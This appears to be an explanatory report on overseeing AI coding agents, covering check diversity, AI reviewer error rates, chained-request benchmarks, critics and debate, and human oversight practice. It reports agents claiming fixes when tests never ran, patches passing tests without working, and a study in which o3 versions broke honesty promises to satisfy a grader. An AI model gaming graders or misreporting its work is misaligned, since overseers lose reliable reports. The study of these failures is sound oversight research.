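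Real checks can miss the same errors, just as independently written versions of a program can fail on the same inputs. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) shows that repeating one check helps less than it would if the repetitions were independent, unless every error is equally hard to find. Two different checks can do better than independent ones would if each tends to find what the other misses.

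The researchers illustrated this with an experiment on railway signalling software, in which 27 students read code and 36 ran tests. Each student examined two programs, each with eight planted faults. From the results for each fault, the researchers calculated that a pair of code readers would miss 24.4% of the faults on average, a pair of testers 30.6%, and a reader paired with a tester 18.9%. Only 15% of the readers missed one of the faults, but 94% of the testers missed it.

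Using different checking methods adds little if they share a source, for example when an agent derives both a property and a formal specification from the circle program's formula.

### The cost of false alarms

If the first check also rejects 10% of the correct programs, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises only slightly, from 14.6% to 16.0%. The bigger problem is that someone has to investigate 70 correct programs, which make up 28% of the 250 rejections. If only 5% of the programs had been wrong, 76% of the rejections would be false alarms.

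False alarms also accumulate if a program must pass every check. Five checks that each independently reject 10% of correct programs would together reject 41% of them. A failed check is therefore a better reason to investigate a program than to reject it automatically.

*Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of ten repair tools. Before filtering, a tool's top-ranked patch was correct in 176 cases. One filter reduced this number to 127 because it discarded correct patches along with wrong ones, while another raised it to 185.

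### Measured results for AI reviewers

AI reviewers raise few false alarms but miss many errors. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches had passed the official tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the reviewers accepted 45–78% of the wrong patches and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones.

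The best setting was Opus 5.5 at high effort. If 16.7% of incoming patches were wrong, 8.8% of those it accepted would be wrong. If half of incoming patches were wrong, 32.5% of those it accepted would be wrong.

A second model from the same family caught few of the wrong patches that the first one missed. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches. Haiku, a smaller model, rejected 27 at high effort, but Opus also rejected 22 of those. Together they missed 21, compared with about 13 if their misses had been independent. Repeating the same review may add almost nothing, since none of 20 repeated Opus reviews changed the verdict.

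Using models from different companies doesn't remove the problem either. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of different models found only 56.7% of the planted errors.

A person should also read the comments on patches that an AI reviewer accepts. The comments described the defect in 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch. Some of these acceptances may have been reasonable, because the original request may not require what the stricter test checks for 32 of the 55 wrong patches. Of the six patches that clearly violated the request, Opus accepted only one at medium or high effort. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose product uses AI reviewers in this way.

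### A five-part record of the evidence

In November 2026, Wu and colleagues proposed a record with five parts for each decision about a patch, based on their analysis of 33 studies. Here is how a reviewer might fill it in for an imagined version of the shop's refund program that counts the 30 days from delivery:

| Part | What to record | Entry for the refund program |
|---|---|---|
| Test provenance and exposure | Who wrote each test, and what the agent saw | The agent wrote 40 tests while looking at the code. The returns manager wrote 20 cases, and the agent saw neither the cases nor the results |
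| Behavioural scope | Which inputs and behaviours the tests cover | Returns up to 60 days after delivery, with and without discounts, including two gift cards. No exchanges |
| Source of the verdict | Where the expected answers come from | Agent's tests: the program's own output. Manager's cases: the written returns policy |
| Execution integrity | Versions, skipped tests, errors and repeated runs | The final version passed all 40 of the agent's tests and completed 19 of the manager's cases. The other case stopped because a customer record was missing |
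| Adjudication | Who settled each disagreement, and why | The program disagreed with the manager once. She rechecked the dates and found her own answer wrong. The policy doesn't cover the gift cards |

Wu and colleagues don't turn the five parts into a score, because strong evidence in one doesn't make up for weak evidence in another. In this record, the 40 passing tests provide almost no support for the refund rule, since their expected answers came from the program. The evidence for accepting the program comes from 17 of the manager's cases. Even if she had chosen them at random, 17 correct results would rule out only failure rates above about 16%, at 95% confidence. A small shop might reasonably accept the program for ordinary returns and have a person handle gift cards and exchanges.

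If the manager had told the agent that a case failed, that case would no longer count as withheld, even if the agent never saw its contents, because the agent could use the result to adjust the program. The manager would then need new cases for the final decision. Wu and colleagues have not yet tested whether keeping such records leads to better decisions.

### Reporting checks that reached no verdict

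A check that stops before it tests anything has neither passed nor failed. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Xueping Gao (2026) describes an agent whose change to Django broke a function the test runner needed to start. Neither of the two requested tests ran, but the agent claimed to have fixed the problem. Gao classified both results as "UNKNOWN". When Gao then used the original function for start-up only and restored the agent's version before the tests began, both tests ran and failed.

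A test can also pass without showing that the requested operation works. In another task, an agent had to repair a "flush" command, which sends waiting text to its destination immediately. The agent made the program flush every time it wrote text. The test wrote some text, called the flush command, wrote more text and checked whether any flush had occurred, so it passed even though the command still did nothing. The patch also caused errors with outputs that accept text but have no flush function. A reviewer should therefore confirm that the test ran the requested operation and that this operation produced the result.

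Some checks run to the end but still give no verdict, often because the rules don't cover the case. Ruiqi Gao (2026), in *AgentEval*, reports these as a range, counting them first as failures and then as passes:

from n₊/N to (n₊ + n?)/N

Here N is the number of completed checks, n₊ is the number that passed and n? is the number without a verdict. For the manager's 19 completed cases, the range is 17/19 to 19/19, or 89% to 100%. The range reflects only the uncertainty about the two cases without a verdict and isn't a confidence interval for future returns. The reviewer should report the interrupted case separately. Leaving out that case and the two without a verdict would give a misleading "17 out of 17".

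### When to stop testing

A team should decide how much testing is enough before it sees the results. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the testing of a nuclear reactor's protection system. The aim was 99% confidence that the system would fail less than once in 1,000 uses. This takes about 4,600 tests without a failure, by the earlier formula for a run of passes.

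If a test fails, the engineers repair the fault and test again. Repeating the same 4,600 tests may not be enough, because even an unreliable system will eventually pass if it gets enough chances. Littlewood and Wright therefore calculate the total number of tests needed, including those before the repair:

| Failures so far | Total tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 |
| 2 | 8,402 |

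If the first failure comes on test 1,000, the repaired system must pass another 5,635 tests, but if it comes on test 4,602, another 2,033 are enough. The rule assumes that the inputs resemble real use, the verdicts are right and the repair introduces no new fault. The last assumption is doubtful if an agent rewrites much of the program, so it would then be safer to require at least 4,602 new tests, and more if the first failure came early.

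A similar problem arises when an agent keeps revising its code until a check accepts it. If each wrong version independently has a 5% chance of being accepted, the chance that at least one of 20 wrong versions gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. The agent may also learn the check's weaknesses from its feedback, as Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut (2026) warn in *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops*.

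The method limits the expected share of accepted results that are wrong. It compares the check's scores with scores from earlier runs whose right answers are known, and divides a fixed allowance for error among the attempts. The method was tested on simulated data and protein design, but not on code.

Wu and colleagues describe a code-repair experiment in which passing a set of AI-written tests became a slightly less reliable sign of a correct patch after the agent had used those tests to revise its work. Before the revisions, 21.8% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet patches that passed the tests failed a withheld evaluation. Afterward, 25.5% did. To reduce this effect, the team can withhold a final check from the agent and limit its number of attempts.

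*STADS* (2018) adapts a method from ecology to help decide when to stop testing on generated inputs. Ecologists estimate the chance that the next animal they see will belong to a new species. In software, a "species" could be a path through the code, and the estimate is the number of paths seen exactly once divided by the number of tests. If 10,000 tests include four such paths, the next test has about a 0.04% chance of finding a new one. But the circle program uses the same path for acute and obtuse triangles, so the estimate would soon fall to zero without revealing the error.

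### When to call an expert

Teams usually call an expert because of unresolved assumptions or disagreements. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (2026) describes a tool that has a model write several versions of a program and groups them by their outputs. If no group contains a large enough share of the versions, the tool declines the task. A team could call an expert in the same situation.

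An expert may also be needed when the versions agree with each other but not with the reference. The reference may be wrong, or the versions may share a mistake, and the expert should check for both. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* recommends checking the reference in this situation and reports investigating three references for this reason.

In other cases, a rough calculation can help. Suppose that a wrong program costs the shop $2,000 on average, and that an hour of the manager's time costs $60 and has an even chance of finding any remaining error. If 14.6% of programs at this stage are wrong, her hour saves an average of 0.146 × 0.5 × $2,000, or $146. If only 2.9% are wrong, it saves $29, which is less than it costs. For software whose errors cost $100,000 on average, the same hour would save about $1,450 even at the lower rate.

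## What oversight of coding agents at scale would need

A manager who knows the returns policy can check the shop's refund program in about an hour. Agents can write far more programs than such people have time to check, and some teams have nobody who knows the subject. Scalable oversight is research into methods that let people with limited time or knowledge judge AI work they could not check unaided. For example, an AI critic may point out possible errors to a human judge, or two AI systems may argue for opposite answers to help the judge decide.

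Early experiments gave the AI systems information that the judge lacked. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), non-experts answered questions about stories they had not read. They were right 60% of the time unaided, 78% after a single AI argued for an answer (consultancy), and 88% after two AIs debated. A debater could help by quoting the passage that settled the question. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many mistakes in consultancies with human judges arose because the AI obscured the relevant evidence.

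A misunderstanding of the domain is harder to judge because no line of the code can confirm or rule it out. A judge who sees the request, the formula and every calculation in the three-point circle program will still approve it if she wrongly believes that the smallest circle must pass through all three points. If she has no opinion about the geometry, she may hear two confident arguments and have no way to choose between them. Even a judge who knows the subject may be unable to confirm a criticism of the code. One scientist in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* thought an AI was right that a check was missing, but had not read all the code and could not rule out that the check was elsewhere.

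### Twenty requests in a row

An undetected error does more damage when an agent keeps building on its own work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) measured this in November with BOBA-Bench, which has 280 chains of 20 requests each, drawn from the histories of 140 open-source Python projects. Each request matches a change the project's developers made, with tests that failed before the change and passed after it. AI models wrote each request's description from those tests, and models from three families had to accept it.

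The agents never saw the tests. They started each request in a new conversation, on whatever code the previous request had left, and nobody told them whether they had succeeded. Ten models attempted every chain eight times. A chain counted as complete if the final program passed all the hidden tests.

On average, the agents completed 95% of individual requests but only 51% of chains. Much of this drop is expected because the chance of a mistake grows with each request. If each of 20 requests independently had a 95% chance of success, all 20 would succeed about 36% of the time (0.95^20). The agents completed 39% of chains without a mistake. In another 12%, they made mistakes but repaired them by the end.

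Mistakes also made later requests more likely to fail. GPT-6 Astra succeeded at 93.9% of requests when no earlier one was still failing, 89.4% when one was, and 69.1% when three or more were. Requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder, which explains part of the difference, but the same requests failed 9 to 19 percentage points less often when the agents started from the developers' code. When their own earlier code had been verified as correct, agents did almost as well as they did with the developers' code, with a gap of less than 4 points for every model.

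The agents' own tests were almost no help in predicting which submissions would fail the hidden tests. Agents ran tests before 97% of their submissions. The hidden-test failure rate was 8.3% for submissions that followed a passing run, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

Cuadron and Gupta then tried agents as the only reviewers. Each model reviewed 1,090 pairs of finished changes, one wrong and one correct, that the same model had written for the same request. Reviewers saw one change at a time and could write and run tests. They were right 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

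| Model | Chains completed | Completed without a mistake on the way | Wrong changes accepted in review | Correct changes rejected in review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7% | 55.8% | 77.0% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6% | 50.5% | 88.9% | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2% | 38.7% | 40.4% | 58.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5% | 38.2% | 92.9% | 1.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2% | 39.8% | 94.4% | 1.2% |
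| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1% | 40.9% | 90.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 50.3% | 37.6% | 41.6% | 57.1% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45.2% | 33.3% | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 33.7% | 92.4% | 3.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2% | 27.5% | 94.8% | 1.6% |

Seven of the models accepted most changes, right or wrong, while the three GPT models rejected about half of each. The GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong changes, compared with 37–52% of other models' wrong changes. The task was hard because the agent that wrote each wrong change had already failed to catch the mistake. Agents looking for known bugs in past open-source changes did better, but they also missed too many to be the only reviewers.

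A small amount of outside information helped more. After each failed request, the researchers told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair the code. Average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%, with gains of 1 to 22 points for individual models. Agents that got this message repaired 28–60% of newly failing tests, while agents that didn't repaired 8–30% during the next request. The repairs also increased the share of chains in which an agent broke something that had worked, by 3 to 9 points.

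Telling an agent once which tests had failed worked about as well as rejecting its work three times without explanation. Occasional false alarms did little harm. In trials with two models, wrongly rejecting one in ten correct submissions lowered completion by at most 2 points, while wrongly rejecting half of them erased most of the gain.

The developers wrote the hidden tests without seeing the agent's code, so the tests can expose an agent's false belief about the domain if they cover the relevant rule and the developers don't share the belief. But the task descriptions come from those same tests and have a median length of 493 words, so they state most of the rules. A description of the shop's program in this style would have told the agent that the 30 days start on delivery. BOBA-Bench therefore mostly measures whether agents follow stated rules and preserve what already works. An AI judge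 attributed 28% of failures to broken existing behaviour and 11% to wrong logic, the category most likely to contain domain errors. The labels are rough, since two AI judges agreed on only 55% of an earlier sample. Only 15 of the projects are scientific or numerical, and 2 concern finance or business.

Cuadron and Gupta suggest that anyone who runs a program can tell when something is wrong, and so could send the message. That works for a crash or a missing button, but someone who receives 13 as the radius of a circle may notice nothing. For domain errors, the message has to come from someone who knows the right answer or a source that contains it. Running the hidden tests cost about a tenth of a cent each time, but that figure excludes the work of writing them.

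### AI critics and debate

In 2024, McAleese and colleagues trained AI critics that found more bugs than paid human reviewers. For the training data, they paid people to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. The human reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They missed bugs mainly because they wrote few comments, but also because they sometimes lacked knowledge the task required, such as knowledge of a particular library. A critic can supply such knowledge, but it can also report bugs that don't exist, and longer critiques contained more bugs of both kinds, real and imaginary.

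Few experiments have tested whether arguments from AI systems can help people who cannot program judge code. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience had to decide which of two outputs a function would produce, with AI systems arguing for the answers. The researchers dropped the project, mainly because models such as Claude 3 Opus were too poor at arguing for wrong answers to easy questions.

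Most later studies used weaker AI models in place of human judges. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* found that debate beat consultancy on every task, including coding, when the researchers randomly assigned the consultant the right or the wrong answer to defend. A coding agent normally argues for an answer it chose itself. In a February 2026 study, Elasky and Nakasako let the AI systems choose their own positions on coding and reasoning tasks, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Showing the judge only the answers, without arguments, worked at least as well as either method. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to accept a plausible argument. The same is likely to happen when both debaters share a false belief about the domain.

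A simpler format has had more success. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model proposes a solution, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic improved the judge's verdicts for one of three pairs of models on programming problems and for both pairs tested on visual logic puzzles. In those three cases, the judge accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. The critic's first message produced nearly all of the gain, so further argument was not worthwhile.

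The critic helped only if it recognised wrong solutions better than the judge did and the judge checked its claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairs, the judge worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. With only five pairs, these conditions are tentative, but they fit the circle program. A critic that also assumes the circle must pass through all three points can't give the judge useful information.

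Using a critic from a different developer or having it work harder helps somewhat. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, used an OpenAI model to review short programs by a Claude model that had passed their visible tests. One reading flagged 10.7% of the faulty programs. Eight readings combined flagged 30.0%, but also 16.0% of the correct programs. In the study by Shen and colleagues, raising Claude Opus 5.5 from low to high effort cut the share of wrong patches it accepted from 67% to 45%.

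Dong also examined the 57 faulty programs that three groups of AI auditors had all missed. Two AI raters agreed that in 44 of them, the fault concerned behaviour that the problem description did not settle. This finding is only suggestive, because Dong, who built the auditing system, made the classification after seeing the results. It is consistent with the shop example, where the request did not specify when the 30 days start.

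### How people oversee agents now

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. Much of the oversight took place before the agent wrote any code, when the developers set limits and planned the work with it. They sometimes watched the agent work, but seldom closely, partly because they gave it small tasks that finished quickly. Afterwards, they reviewed the result.

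When reviewing finished code, the developers relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a record of what it had done, took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the output for anything odd, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language learned within the past month and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another felt more confident when two different agents agreed, but such agreement is weak evidence because different models often make the same mistakes. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and 12 of the 17 developers worked for the same company as the researchers, so habits may differ today or at other companies. But all four shortcuts can miss a false assumption when the plan, the code and the tests are all based on it.

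*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, October 2026) describes a person who could not review code. She had no formal training in software engineering but ran a platform that agents had written to handle a healthcare practice's scheduling, payroll and other work. A separate agent reviewed each change, and she asked models from several companies for independent advice on difficult decisions.

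She kept control over a few decisions. She approved or revised each plan, tried the new feature on a private copy of the platform, and decided what went into the live system. She also approved each lesson before the agents could store it for later sessions. The agents had no access to live data.

This worked well for anything she could see on a page, but less well for hidden functions such as backups. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. One report left checks that had returned no result out of its pass rate. In the most serious incident, a monitor wrongly classified a long-running job as failed and repeatedly tried to repair it, which disrupted the platform.

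She responded by recreating past failures to confirm that the new tests caught them. Ferris and Bonilla later compared her checks with four outside lists of security concerns, and the checks covered 69 of the 84 items (82.1%). This is one case with no comparison group, and it doesn't show that the platform was secure. But the backup monitors failed in the same way as many tests in spectroxide, by confirming something easy to measure that was not what the user needed.

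Taken together, these studies suggest five requirements for overseeing agents that write more code than experts can read:

- an authority outside the model
- expert time spent on properties, relations and counterexamples instead of lines of code
- a measured rate at which each check misses domain errors
- checks that still work after developers train or select agents on them
- a route to a person for cases that no check can settle

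### An authority outside the model

BOBA-Bench provides the clearest evidence for the first requirement. A message containing one true fact from outside helped every model on average, although the models' own tests and reviews had been almost worthless.

A file that an agent wrote is a poor outside source for checking a report by the same agent. Dong tested a program that checks whether each number in a scientific report matches the file it cites. The program caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their own files, but none of the 25 in which the report, the results file and the log all contained the same wrong result. An AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25 and gave a sound reason for 21, which suggests that an AI with broader knowledge can sometimes see such errors.

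In another of Dong's tests, a program written from a dataset's documentation flagged 92 of 140 items with planted faults, and the AI auditor flagged 65. Together they flagged 112, so it was worth using both, though they also wrongly flagged 2.9% of the clean items. The 28 faults that both missed show that documentation has gaps too, like the shop's policy on gift cards. Documentation can also be wrong, and a mistaken specification can lead an agent to damage correct code.

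### Where experts should spend their time

Ferris and Bonilla cite a developer whose team's output grew from a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. If an expert could read 300 lines an hour, 15,000 lines would take 50 hours. Some developers interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues also felt they had to review everything again after each correction, because the agent might have changed something else. Zhong and colleagues found that people exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-written code than on human-written code.

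Writing a rule takes time, but a person only has to do it once, and a computer can then check the code against it after every change. The returns manager could probably state the refund policy and a dozen awkward cases in the time it takes to read a few hundred lines of code.

The physicists working on spectroxide found five serious errors while rarely reading the code, but a later AI review found two more defects. It may be best for agents to do most of the code reading while experts write the rules and judge disagreements, though no study has yet compared this with expert reading when both take the same amount of time.

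### Measuring what the checks miss

A team can measure its whole review process by planting domain errors. An expert takes programs known to be correct, builds a plausible misunderstanding of the domain into some of them, and sends them all through the usual checks without telling reviewers which ones were changed. If the process catches all of 20 planted errors, the earlier formula for a run of passes gives a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the share it misses. With 60 planted errors, all caught, the bound falls to about 5%. The result applies only to errors like the planted ones, so a team should report textbook mistakes, such as getting the leap-year rule wrong, separately from breaches of a private policy.

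Planted errors can differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted errors were harder to catch and more severe than bugs people had already found in ordinary use. False beliefs that agents have held, such as the one about circles, are a better source of examples, provided the team keeps those examples private.

The supposedly correct programs also need checking. Dong read every alarm the auditor raised on reports and data that were meant to be clean, and found that some alarms pointed to real defects Dong had introduced by accident. Otherwise, these correct findings would have counted as false alarms.

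### Checks that agents train on

A check's miss rate can become out of date once developers use the check to train an agent. Suppose 70% of an agent's programs are correct, 15% contain errors that the check always catches, and 15% contain a domain error that it never catches. The check misses half of the wrong programs. Developers then reward the agent for programs that pass, until it no longer makes the errors that the check catches. If the other programs keep their proportions, about 82% are now correct and 18% contain the domain error. The agent has improved, but the check now misses every wrong program, and a team relying on the old miss rate would wrongly expect it to catch half of them.

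Selecting among finished solutions can be enough to make the chosen code less reliable. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, had a weak AI judge score many solutions to each of ten programming problems, and simulated choosing the one it scored highest. As the number of solutions to choose from rose to 20, the chosen solutions scored higher but were less often correct. Showing the judge a critique of each solution removed this effect. Ten problems are too few to tell how general the result is.

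Training can also teach an agent to pay attention to the check itself. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and a second copy on documents in which these preferences were reversed.

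Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to be honest. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The effect of this belief about the grader grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training. These were research versions with implanted beliefs, so the figures don't apply directly to commercial agents.

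An agent may write the wrong domain rule even when it could have written the right one. If the shop's visible tests wrongly count from the order date, an agent that optimizes for the grader's score may do the same, even if it has read the policy. Højmark and colleagues point out that such an agent behaves exactly like a well-intentioned one as long as the grader rewards the right behaviour. A team therefore needs some cases in which the visible check and the real policy disagree. It must keep these cases out of training and should measure the miss rate again after each round of training.

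### Passing unresolved cases to people

The healthcare platform's overactive monitor shows why an uncertain result shouldn't trigger an automatic repair. Dong's system can pass a change to a person when the AI auditor flags a problem that no ordinary check confirms.

Each question should go to someone who can settle it, since the developers in the interviews tended to trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects. A question about gift cards should go to the returns manager, and one about the resistance of air to a heating engineer. The number of questions also has to stay manageable. If agents make 1,000 changes a week and a person has to spend 20 minutes on 3% of them, that takes 10 hours. At 30%, it takes 100 hours, and people will probably start approving changes without checking them. Recording each answer as a written rule and a stored case keeps the same question from coming back.

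### An experiment at equal expert time

No published study has compared these methods on domain errors with equal expert time, but this experiment could. Researchers would collect programs in several fields, such as tax, building physics and business policy, each too long to read in an hour. Agents would take each program through four versions, as happens in real projects. In half the cases, one version would be based on a false belief that an agent had actually held, or on an expert's imitation of one.

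Experts would receive 50 minutes for the first version, the median time in McAleese and colleagues' study, and 10 minutes for each of the other three. The researchers would assign each case at random to one of four methods:

| Method | What the expert does |
|---|---|
| Reading | Reads the code and its tests |
| Critic | Reads the code with one AI critique |
| Debate | Judges an exchange between an agent that defends the code and one that criticises it |
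| Rules | Writes properties, relations and difficult cases, which an agent turns into tests, and examines the failures |

All the experts would have the same policies and textbooks, so that the study compared their methods rather than their information. Time spent on false alarms would count towards the time limit. The main results would be the share of wrong programs the experts accepted and the share of correct ones they rejected.

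The researchers would need about 95 faulty cases per method to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a method that catches 40% of the errors and one that catches 60%. Testing four methods, with as many correct cases as faulty ones, would take 760 cases and about 1,000 hours of expert time. The 2024 debate experiments used a similar amount of time, although their judges did not need to be experts.

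In a second stage, agents would revise their programs up to ten times in response to each method's feedback, and new experts would look for the remaining errors. A method that did well at first but missed far more errors in this stage would be suitable for occasional checks but not for training. If experts who read the code with one critique caught as many errors as those who wrote rules, even by the fourth version, the case for moving experts away from reading code would be much weaker.
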